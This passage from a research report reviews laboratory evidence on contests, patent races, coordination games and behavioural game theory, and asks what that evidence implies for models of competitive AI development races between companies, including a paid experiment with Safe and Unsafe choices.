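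In experiments, people waste more than that. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of this game. Of these, 28 found significant overspending, ranging from 10% to 256% above equilibrium, with a median of 72%. At the median rate, two players competing for a $100 prize would spend $43 each and gain $7 instead of $25. In some of the studies, subjects lost money on average.

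However, the median is a poor guide to a race between two rivals, because overspending grows with the number of players. In an experiment Sheremeta describes, Lim and colleagues found overspending of 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Sheremeta's regression across the 30 studies predicts only about 22% for two players who change opponents and start with as much money as the prize is worth.

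### Why people overspend

Fear of the rival does not explain overspending well in a two-player contest. A player who expects the rival to spend *y* on a prize worth *V* does best to spend √(*Vy*) − *y*, which never exceeds *V*/4. If the prize is $100 and the rival is expected to spend $50, the best reply is about $21. Someone who wants only money should never spend more than $25 on that prize, whatever they believe about the other player. Subjects overspend even when they can see what the rival has spent before they choose.

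Mistakes explain part of the overspending. If the rival spends the equilibrium amount of $25, a player who spends $50 instead of $25 gives up about $8 on average, whereas a player who spends nothing gives up $25, so it costs less to err on the high side. How much money subjects have also limits how far they can err. In an experiment by Sheremeta, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, with an equilibrium of 22.5 each. Subjects who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Choosing at random would have produced averages of 30 and 20. The two studies in the review that found no significant overspending had also set low limits. Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017), who reanalysed the same 30 studies, found that the effect of extra money weakens as the amount grows and may eventually reverse.

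Many people also seem to enjoy winning. At the end of another of Sheremeta's experiments, subjects could spend money to win a prize of zero, and more than 40% did. Those who spent more on the worthless prize had also tended to spend more on the real one. Some may have been confused or thought the experimenter expected them to spend something. But Mago and colleagues estimated that 67% of their subjects valued earning more than their rivals for its own sake.

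Overspending shrinks when players divide the prize in proportion to their spending instead of competing for all of it. Sharing makes expected earnings easier to work out, and no single player wins everything. By analogy, AI companies that expect to share a market should overspend less than companies that expect one of them to take it all. Overspending also shrinks when players can talk to each other. Two contestants who can do so usually agree to spend close to nothing, and subjects in other experiments often avoided the contest by offering side payments or tossing a coin, even when the result of the toss wasn't binding.

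### Auctions where the loser pays

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their own bid and the highest bidder always wins, whereas in Tullock's contest a player who spends less can still win. No fixed bid can be an equilibrium in the auction, because a rival could beat it by a cent. In equilibrium, each of two players picks a bid at random between 0 and the prize's value, *V*, with every amount equally likely. A bid of *x* then wins with probability *x*/*V*, so its expected winnings equal the bid, and no bid in that range does better than another. On average, the two players together spend *V* and make no net gain. In experiments, groups of three or more regularly spend more than the equilibrium amount, but pairs don't always do so.

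Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction Game* (1971) describes a version in which bidders can respond to each other. The auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must pay too. Someone who has bid 95 cents against a bid of $1 loses 95 cents by stopping, but would lose only 5 cents by winning at $1.05. The rival then faces the same choice. Shubik reported that the two bidders often paid between three and five dollars in total. The game was a parlour game, not a controlled experiment, but it illustrates how both sides can end up bidding more than the prize is worth through a series of steps that each look sensible.

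Competition for rank does not always produce this excess. According to Sheremeta, average effort is close to what theory predicts in rank-order tournaments, where the player with the best result wins but luck also affects results. These tournaments resemble a race in which a small lead improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee it.

### Leaders and followers in patent races

In patent-race experiments, two players invest round by round until one has made enough progress to win. Unlike in a one-off contest, one player can get ahead, and both can see it. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) found that real patent races are common, especially in information technology. Some theories predict that such races will often be calm, because a player who falls clearly behind should give up, and the leader can then slow down.

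Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested this prediction with 94 subjects who ran 470 races in Montreal. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8, and if both invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research. In equilibrium, tied players each buy two points in every round. If one player leads by two points or more, the trailing player quits at once and the leader buys one point a round until the end.

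If both players start from zero, they earn a total of 10.4 in equilibrium, out of a possible 16.8. If one starts two points ahead, they earn 17.2, the maximum possible. The table shows how much subjects actually invested in "long" races, which started far from the finish, and "short" races, which started halfway there.

| Position at the start of a round | Equilibrium investment | Average, long races | Average, short races |
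|---|---|---|---|
| **Level** | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| **Ahead** | 1, if ahead by two or more | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| **Behind** | 0, if behind by two or more | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The averages in the table include rounds in which the gap was a single point. In those rounds, it is consistent with equilibrium for the leader to buy two points and for the follower to try to catch up, so the averages overstate the departure from theory. But the pairs also lost money through excess investment in races that began with a clear leader, where the equilibrium prediction is no loss. Most of the followers' investment was futile, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Followers invested less in the second half of each session, though, whether the long or the short races came first.

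Earlier experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known model by Harris and Vickers in which progress depends partly on luck. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races with a succession of prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the parameters determine whether the players keep competing or one gains a permanent lead and total research falls. The subjects reacted to these changes far less than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the game one player did end up with an entrenched lead. Their 2008 working paper of the same title reports that investment was highest when rivals were close.

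In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. If followers persist when they should give up, as many of these subjects did, and leaders keep up their pace in response, a clear lead will produce less safety than the model predicts. The model has less room to overstate safety when rivals are level, because it already predicts that they will take no precautions.

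Subjects in patent-race experiments can also cooperate. In an experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie describe, players could choose to do their research jointly. They were more likely to do so if they started in equal positions, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Cooperation often breaks down in a similar way in the last rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

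### Gambling to catch up

A player who is behind can also take more risk. Suppose a follower trails by 10 points with one move left, and the leader's score will not change. A safe move that keeps the gap at 10 points is certain to lose. A gamble that adds or subtracts 20 points with equal probability wins half the time. The gamble does not raise the follower's average score, but losing by 30 points is no worse than losing by 10.

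Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010) used a model and a laboratory experiment to examine how a leader and a follower choose between risky and safe strategies. In the model, the leader can protect its lead by copying the follower if their gambles tend to succeed or fail together, but should usually play safe if they don't. Most subjects behaved roughly as the model predicted. If two AI companies took the same technical shortcut, their gambles would probably tend to succeed or fail together, so a leader could have a reason to match a reckless rival.

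Professionals with large rewards at stake take risks too. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. Lifters just behind the leaders took more risks than those in front or those far down the ranking. Fernández Domingos and Han found more Unsafe choices among participants who had fallen behind in their AI race experiment. They cite other experiments in which people took more risks when their chance of winning was low or the winner took a larger share.

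Equilibrium theory predicts such gambling, so the gambling is little evidence that equilibrium overstates racing. A model that assumes all developers are equally advanced leaves this behaviour out, and may understate the danger from a company or state that is close behind the leader.

### Failing to coordinate

Contestants have opposed interests, so some waste is unsurprising. In coordination games, players want the same outcome, but large groups often fail to reach it.

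In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people play a minimum-effort game. Each person privately chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. Everyone would earn $1.30 if all chose 7, and 70 cents if all chose 1. A person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 would get only 10 cents.

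If everyone chooses the same effort, that is a Nash equilibrium, whatever the level. Raising your own effort by one costs you 10 cents and doesn't change the group's minimum. Lowering it by one saves 10 cents but reduces the minimum, which costs you 20. There are seven such equilibria, and all the players prefer the one at 7. Almost a third of the subjects chose 7 in the first round, but by the tenth, 72% chose 1, and the minimum was 1 in all seven groups.

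The size of the group helps to explain the collapse. Suppose a player considers only efforts of 7 and 1, and expects the others to do the same. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if there is at least an even chance that everybody else will choose it. A single partner must therefore be at least 50% likely to choose 7, but with 14 others who choose independently, each must be more than 95% likely to do so. When Van Huyck and colleagues paired people with a fixed partner, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there. On this evidence, two AI developers could maintain a common standard of care much more easily than a dozen could. With five developers, the same calculation requires each of the other four to be about 84% likely to comply.

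People also choose lower effort when effort costs more. In *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005), paired players chose efforts between 110 and 170, with new partners each round. Each player received the lower of the two efforts minus a fraction of their own. Average effort ended near 160 when the fraction was a quarter and near 125 when it was three quarters. Nash equilibrium does not predict this difference, because in both cases any effort level is an equilibrium if both players choose it. As with the bonus in the traveller's dilemma, people respond to how much a wrong guess about the other player would cost them.

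Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992) that non-binding messages can solve the coordination problem if both players send them. In their stag hunt, two players who cooperated earned 1,000 points each, a player who cooperated alone earned nothing, and the safe choice always earned 800. Cooperating was therefore the better choice only for a player who was at least 80% sure the other would cooperate. Without messages, pairs almost never cooperated by the later rounds. Pairs cooperated about half the time when one player could announce a choice beforehand, and about nine times in ten when both could.

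The groups that sank to the lowest effort were playing a Nash equilibrium, though they would have preferred a different one, so these experiments do not show that people race more than equilibrium predicts. Like the repeated dilemmas, they are evidence against assuming that rivals will settle on the better equilibrium when there is more than one. When rivals cannot communicate, and the group is large or caution requires a large sacrifice, the worse equilibrium is often the more accurate prediction.

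### Which of these games an AI race resembles

People behave differently in cooperative and competitive games partly because of where the equilibrium lies. In the traveller's dilemma it is the lowest possible claim, so every mistake, experiment or act of kindness looks like cooperation. In Tullock's contest people can spend less or more than the equilibrium, and they mostly spend more. Sheremeta's subjects with 40 to spend looked restrained and those with 60 looked aggressive, though they were playing for the same prize. A race model that predicts no safety at all can only overstate racing, but several of the models predict partial or complete safety, and those can understate it.

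The payoffs also differ. A large reward for rank leads people to make claims nearer the equilibrium in the traveller's dilemma and to put in more than the equilibrium effort in many contests. AI companies compete for rank, but it is uncertain how much more the leader will earn than the follower.

Like contestants, AI companies pay for chips and training runs whether or not they win, whereas players in the traveller's dilemma spend nothing. A company could spend too much on research and still test its models thoroughly. Overspending becomes dangerous when faster research leaves less time for safety work, as in Gan's model, which includes a contest of this type. If AI companies overspent as experimental subjects do, they would race harder than they do in the model's equilibrium for any given prize.

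AI rivals can see much of each other's progress through released models. This lets each side reward the other's restraint, which sustains cooperation in repeated dilemmas, but it also helps a follower judge when to gamble. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how close the finish seems.

Like the traveller's dilemma, the contest experiments have no shared catastrophe, since a subject who overspends cannot destroy the prize for both players. Minimum-effort games are closer to a shared catastrophe because one careless player spoils the result for everyone. Although these games offer no prize for finishing first that might tempt players to be careless, large groups still ended up at the lowest level of effort because each player expected someone else to be careless.

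## What theories of actual behaviour predict for a race

People hold back more than Nash equilibrium predicts in the centipede game and less in most contests, so a forecast for an AI race needs a theory that can account for both. Race models based on Nash equilibrium usually assume that each player chooses the option with the highest payoff, predicts the others' choices correctly and cares only about its own payoff. Quantal response equilibrium drops the first assumption, level-k reasoning drops the second, and theories of social preferences drop the third.

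### Mistakes that depend on their cost

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995. In the most common version, called logit, a player chooses Unsafe with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*kd*)),

where *d* is how much more the player expects to earn from Unsafe than from Safe, and *k* is the player's precision. At *k* = 0 the player might as well toss a coin, and as *k* grows the player almost always picks the better option.

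When *k* is 1, a player chooses Unsafe 73% of the time if it pays 1 more than Safe, and 95% of the time if it pays 3 more. If Safe pays 1 more, so that *d* is −1, the player still chooses Unsafe 27% of the time. A player who never made mistakes would always choose Unsafe in the first two cases and never in the third. Noise therefore reduces racing where Nash equilibrium predicts racing and increases it where Nash equilibrium predicts restraint.

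These effects do not cancel out if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose two developers choose independently. When *d* is 1 for both, there is only a 7% chance that both play Safe, so noise seldom prevents a race. When *d* is −1, there is a 47% chance that at least one plays Unsafe. With five developers, this rises to 79%.

In most games, *d* also depends on what the rival does, so one player's mistakes change the other's incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, the payoff from Unsafe is 1 higher than from Safe against a Safe rival and 2 higher against an Unsafe one. If the rival plays Unsafe with probability *q*, then *d* is 1 + *q*. In equilibrium both players choose Unsafe with the same probability, so *q* must equal 1/(1 + exp(−*k*(1 + *q*))). At *k* = 1, *q* is 87%. The same calculation gives very different results for the two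 stag hunts.

| | Unsafe play in Nash equilibrium | Unsafe play in logit equilibrium, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 100% | 87% |
| **Stag hunt with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs** | 0% or 100% | 20% |
| **Textbook stag hunt** | 0% or 100% | 94% |

A player whose rival is equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe should play Safe in the first stag hunt, where Safe is the better choice if the rival's chance of playing it is above one third. The threshold in the textbook version is three quarters, so the player should play Unsafe. When precision is low, each player's reaction to the other's mistakes pushes both further towards Safe in the first game and towards Unsafe in the textbook version. At *k* = 4, both games again have one equilibrium in which players almost never race and another in which they almost always do. Noise can lead to restraint or racing, depending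 on how much a player loses by being the only one to hold back.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, compare logit predictions with data from prisoner's dilemma experiments. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, joint cooperation paid 8 and joint defection 3.5, while a player who defected alone got 10 and the other got nothing. Subjects cooperated 20–25% of the time in the later rounds, and the logit model with a precision of 0.4 predicts about 22%. With the same precision, it predicts about 15% for the payoffs that Andreoni and Miller used, and their subjects mostly cooperated 10–20% of the time when they changed partners every round. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a precision that fits one experiment to fit another.

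Quantal response equilibrium never predicts, at any level of precision, that most players will choose Safe in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as long as their mistakes do not systematically favour one option. Noise can have a much larger effect when no option is dominant. In the traveller's dilemma, a few mistakenly high claims make it more profitable for others to claim high amounts, which encourages still higher claims. According to *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005), the logit equilibrium can put almost all claims near the top of the range while the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom.

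Armstrong and colleagues' race between two equally capable teams is close to a traveller's dilemma, so at low enmity, noise in the teams' choices could keep safety well above the predicted zero. But if one team's lead is large enough for it to choose total safety, any mistake it makes can only reduce its safety.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In level-k models, players reason only a fixed number of steps about what others will do. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

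In the original traveller's dilemma, players claim between $2 and $100. If level 0 claims $100, each step of reasoning lowers the claim by $1, so level 1 claims $99 and level 4 claims $96. Reaching the equilibrium claim of $2 takes 98 steps. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (Tong, 2020) reports that most estimates put people between one and four steps, which would leave their claims high.

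The prediction depends heavily on the starting belief. If level 0 claims the middle amount, $51, the same four steps lead to $47. If level 0 chooses at random, with every claim equally likely, level 1 claims $96 or $97. Claims depend on R, the bonus for undercutting, only with the random start. When claims can range from 20 to 180, a level-1 player who expects the top claim chooses 179 whether R is 5 or 20, but one who expects random play chooses about 170 when R is 5 and about 140 when R is 20.

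Tong and David Freeman tested these starting beliefs on 60 students, who each played 30 rounds with varying limits and no feedback. They classified 27% as playing the Nash equilibrium, although some of these students may have chosen the lowest number because they liked it. Another 33% started from an expected claim and undercut it by a few steps. Of this group, 55% started from the top of the range, 40% from the middle and one student from random play. The remaining 40% did not seem to reason about the other player, and most of them claimed the maximum. Yet average claims fell from 60% of the way up the range to 48% when R rose from 5 to 20, and recovered when R returned to 5. Level-k reasoning from the top or the middle cannot explain this response to R unless the players also make mistakes whose likelihood depends on how much they cost.

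In a stag hunt, every higher level plays whatever level 0 plays, so the prediction depends entirely on whether level 0 is assumed to play Safe or Unsafe. In a prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 plays Unsafe under either assumption. The race between equally capable teams lies between these two cases. If the teams start from full precautions and each step of reasoning trims safety slightly, a few steps do little harm. But a team that expects its rival to take no precautions gains nothing by taking any itself.

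Developers probably would not start from the safe end, as many players of the traveller's dilemma do. In that game, the highest claim is an obvious number that both travellers would like to receive. By contrast, people who object to slowing down AI development usually start from the belief that rivals will keep racing. Tong also cites experiments in which the labels on the options influenced where players started. Calling a game a "race" might have a similar influence, so the high claims in neutrally worded experiments may not show what developers expect of each other.

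### Caring about the rival's payoff

A weight, *w*, on the rival's payoff can represent a player's social preferences. It is positive for altruism and negative for spite. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a player facing a Safe rival gets 3 + 3*w* from Safe and 4 from Unsafe, since an exploited rival gets nothing, so Safe is better if *w* is above one third. Against an Unsafe rival, Safe gives 4*w* and Unsafe gives 2 + 2*w*, so Safe is better only if *w* is above 1. Two moderately altruistic players, with *w* between one third and 1, are therefore in a stag hunt and may still race if they distrust each other.

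Spite can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, a player who puts weight *w* on the rival's payoff gets 5 + 5*w* from Safe and 3 from Unsafe when the rival plays Safe. If *w* is below −0.4, Unsafe is better whatever the rival plays. Against a Safe rival, the player then gives up 2 points to lower the rival's payoff by 5. This motive is plausible, since many subjects in contest experiments seem to value beating their rivals for its own sake.

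Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model has a similar effect, but it need not involve ill will. A company may lose by coming second because the winner takes its customers. Suppose that, in material terms, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0.5 if its rival's works and 0 in a disaster. If the team also gives weight to its rival's payoff, the value of each outcome changes, and so does the level of enmity. The leader's safety depends on the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to undercut. The table shows the result for a leader who is ahead by 0.2.

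| Follower's weight on the leader's payoff | Value to the follower if its own AI works | Value to the follower if the leader's AI works | Equivalent enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **−0.5** | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

A modeller who estimates enmity from profits alone will overstate racing if the rivals wish each other well, and understate it if they wish each other ill. If the estimate already includes hostility, as it might for two rival states, adding spite would count the same motive twice.

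Altruism towards the public less clearly leads to restraint. An altruistic developer sees a catastrophe as worse, which gives it a reason to slow down. But if it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's, it may conclude that it can protect the public best by finishing first.

Under reciprocity, the weight depends on how the rival behaves. Suppose a player cares about a rival that plays Safe and resents one that plays Unsafe. In the prisoner's dilemma, this player responds to Safe with Safe if its goodwill is strong enough (*w* above one third), and always responds to Unsafe with Unsafe. When both players have that much goodwill, both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are equilibria. Reciprocity is also vulnerable to mistakes. If two developers each copy the other's last move, one accidental Unsafe choice will pass back and forth between them until one of them makes another mistake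 or forgives. Fernández Domingos and Han note that AI race models have often left out players' responsiveness to each other. Adding it could make the models predict less racing between rivals that start cautiously, and more once either has taken a risk.

### Imitation with random variation

In the evolutionary account of the traveller's dilemma, players imitate each other, as in Han and colleagues' race model, and occasionally change strategy at random, which biologists call mutation. The account doesn't assume any reasoning or feelings about the rival. The strength of selection is how much earnings influence whom players copy. When selection is strong, they nearly always copy whoever earns more.

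Iyer, Reyes and Killingback (2014), in *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas*, note that the standard evolutionary equations, which have no random element, do not explain how people play the Traveler's Dilemma. Manapat, Rand and colleagues (2012), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics resolve the Traveler's Dilemma*, modelled a finite population with mutation and found that high claims can do well when selection is weak. Their model fits the experimental pattern without assuming that anyone is generous.

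Variety in the population helps to explain this result. If everyone claims nearly the same amount, a player gains by undercutting the others, and claims gradually fall. But a player who claims very little forgoes a large payoff against high claimers, who remain in the population if mutation keeps many different claims in circulation. Against an even mix of claims, the most profitable claim is near the top when R is small and at the bottom when R is large, so random variation can account for both patterns in the experiments. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2023) also attributes high claims to diversity among players.

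Selection may well be weak among AI companies. A company's success depends on talent, funding and luck as well as on its safety policy, so its rivals may learn little from it about whether caution is an advantage. The effect of weak selection depends on the game. In the traveller's dilemma, random variation can only raise claims above the equilibrium. When the only options are Safe and Unsafe, it pushes the share of each towards 50%, much as low precision does in the logit formula. This reduces racing where imitation would otherwise lead to a race and increases it where imitation would lead to restraint.

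The account also may not apply to other games. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026) simulates a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the division or leave both with nothing. A high mutation rate matched human behaviour less well than a low one. A combination of mutation and selection that fits the traveller's dilemma is therefore weak evidence about how companies would behave in a race.

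### The risk of fitting anything

Quantal response equilibrium, which allows for players' errors, can explain too much if the researcher is free to choose how those errors are distributed. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that its general form can then match any pattern of play in any single game with a finite number of options, even if the errors average zero and are independent across options.

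For example, suppose the payoff is 2 for Unsafe and 1 for Safe. A player estimates Unsafe's payoff correctly but overestimates Safe's by 2 in 90% of cases and underestimates it by 18 in the other 10%. These errors average zero, yet the player chooses Safe, the worse option, 90% of the time. A researcher could fit almost any amount of restraint in an AI race by assuming errors like these.

Goeree and colleagues replied in 2005 by restricting how players may respond to payoffs. In their "regular" version, every option has some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs. An option becomes more likely to be chosen if its payoff rises, and a better option is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one. The example above breaks the last rule. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, a later paper by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, addresses the same objection with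 a theory that predicts a set of possible outcomes without requiring a specific formula for the errors.

Haile and colleagues recommend observing the same people in several games and assuming that the distribution of their errors stays the same. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, did this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Under the usual assumptions, including logit errors, they rejected quantal response for 70% of participants. They rejected it for only 30% when they allowed each person's errors and attitude to money to take almost any form. This flexible test nearly always rejected quantal response for simulated level-k players, so it can still detect a false theory. But the data strongly contradicted the logit formula, partly because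 participants tended to pick whichever option was at the top of the screen.

The percentages in the logit examples above are illustrations, not forecasts. Capra and colleagues could explain traveller's dilemma claims at different values of R with a single value of the precision parameter, but other researchers have found that one value fits poorly across different kinds of games. Nobody knows which value would describe an AI company, and it depends on the units in which the modeller measures payoffs. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it requires only that players are more likely to choose better options.

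Level-k and social-preference models can also be adjusted to predict more or less racing. A critic who believes that race models exaggerate racing could assume that developers start from a trusting belief about their rival or put a generous weight on the rival's payoff. Someone who believes that race models understate it could assume a hostile belief or weight instead. Either choice needs evidence about the developers themselves.

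### When reasoning is what stops the race

Players who fail at backward induction usually do better as a group in the centipede game, but the same failure could prolong an AI race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, backward induction leads two rational firms to stop at the threshold, so firms that fail at it could race for longer. This is an inference from their model, not an experimental finding, and it depends on how the firms fail.

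Suppose a firm understands that it should stop if its rival has stopped, but not that its rival would respond in the same way. It expects the rival to continue regardless, so it continues too. If both firms think like this, the race goes on until disaster strikes. Either firm can prevent this by taking the second step, which is to realise that its rival would follow, and so stopping first. If each firm had a one-in-four chance of taking that step, roughly the rate for a two-step argument in Levitt and colleagues' number game, neither would stop first in 56% of races. If firms took between one and four steps, as most experimental subjects seem to, many could manage the argument for two firms but few could manage the longer one for six.

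Random mistakes would have a different effect, because they could end a race that neither firm had reasoned its way out of. A firm that means to stop might carry on for a while by mistake, but a firm that means to continue might also stop by mistake, and in this model it cannot start again. Its rival then needs only the first step of the argument to decide to stop too. Such accidents would have to be frequent to help much. If a disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average, each firm had a 10% chance per unit of stopping by accident, and the other followed at once, disaster would still come first about 83% of the time.

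Restraint in a race with no known end requires foresight, though not backward induction. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, a firm that considers only the current round compares 3 points for restraint with 4 for breaking away, so it races even if later rounds would make restraint worth more.

A firm could also stop without working through any of these arguments. Managers who were frightened by a failed safety test, or who had a rule against releasing systems they did not understand, might stop much earlier than the rational firms in *Racing to Ruin*. The inference is strongest for firms that calculate their own profits carefully but give little thought to how a rival would respond if they stopped.

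## Experiments framed as an AI race

The games in the previous sections are only analogies for an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han turned the race model by Han and colleagues into an online game that people could play for money. According to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, nobody had used paid experiments of this kind to study AI risks when their project began in 2023.

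### The rules

The experimenters recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and 340 of them finished. Of the rest, 27 failed a comprehension test and most of the others ran out of time. Each participant played one race against an anonymous rival. The experimenters asked participants to imagine they represented companies competing for "technological supremacy" and labelled the two options SAFE and UNSAFE, but the instructions did not mention AI.

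In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Players also earned points every round. A's points come first in each cell.

| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, there was a 20% chance after each round that it would end, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

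The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback. Players who tied each faced their own risk. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback and kept the points from each round.

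Without the setback, the game would not be a dilemma, because two players earn more per round if both play Unsafe than if both play Safe. Over nine rounds, two players who always play Safe earn 59 points each, while two who always play Unsafe earn 68 each before any setback. The Unsafe players' average falls below 59 once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

### What participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han compare behaviour with the equilibria of a simplified game that allows only four strategies. Players can choose to play Safe every time, play Unsafe every time, start with Safe and then copy the rival's previous move, or start with Unsafe and then copy. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies are to play Unsafe every time and to start with Unsafe and then copy. Two players using these strategies never play Safe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to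 start with Safe and then copy, so neither ever plays Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe choices in equilibrium, four strategies** | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **Unsafe choices by participants, from round 2** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **Average points each if both always play Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Average points each if both always play Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10% and 60%, people raced less than this benchmark predicts, and at 90% they raced more. At 10%, a pair does slightly better if both always play Unsafe, so the shortfall there is not a sign of cooperation. Only the group at 60% avoided some of the racing that would have hurt both players.

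It avoided less than half of the damage. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data and found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. If the winner of a nine-round race plays Unsafe 64% of the time and the loser 48%, they average about 42 points each at a maximum risk of 60%. That is 15 more than in the equilibrium, but 17 fewer than if both showed restraint. At a maximum risk of 90%, they average about 31.

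Participants also varied widely around these averages, with some hardly ever playing Unsafe and others almost always playing it. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the broad pattern with a model in which players imitate each other, but only by making imitation very noisy. In the best-fitting version, when a player compares earnings with someone who has 60 points more, the player copies that person only about 65% of the time. With strong selection, meaning that players nearly always copy higher earners, the same model predicts 99%, 98% and 2% Unsafe play in the three groups. The data therefore fit a population that responds weakly to payoffs, which would explain the departures from the benchmark in both directions.

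### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. The two groups behaved almost identically, though the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more because paired players influence each other. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

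The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that behaviour differed from their original model. This group played Unsafe more often than the other two (a caption in the paper mistakenly gives the opposite direction). The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of participants' averages, but that comparison treats two people who were reacting to each other as independent. The difference is not significant in regressions that allow for this and control for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk.

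The experimenters also ran the three versions at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69% of the group facing a 10% risk but only 23% of the group facing a 60% risk. The regressions showed no clear effect of nationality, but randomly assigning people to the three risk levels on the same days would have been more convincing.

### Rivals' moves and falling behind

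After finding support for neither prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. They describe these analyses as exploratory, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the patterns.

The clearest finding is that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one of the main regressions, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This looks like the conditional cooperation that is common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But in a supplementary regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the apparent response to the rival may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

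The results of the two regressions differ more sharply on the effect of the player's own last move. It has no significant effect in the main analysis but is the strongest predictor in the supplementary one, where people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to do so again. The paper does not resolve this conflict. If the supplementary result is right, many participants may have been alternating between speed and caution to limit their risk, rather than being drawn deeper into a race.

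The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support than the finding about rivals' moves. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant when the regression includes the player's first move and not significant when it doesn't. Among players who had just played Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to continue. Cause and effect are also hard to separate because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal.

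Even if the effect is real, it may not come from fear. Choosing Unsafe earns 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does, and only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose has nothing to gain from caution. In the patent races run by Kassab and Xie, by contrast, followers who kept investing were usually wasting their money. A company in second place in a real AI race is not in quite the same position as either kind of player, because it could still cause a disaster.

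### A benchmark with only four strategies

The claim that people raced too much at 90% depends on the benchmark's four strategies. None of them lets a player hold back for a while and then race ahead, which was an attractive option in the game people actually played.

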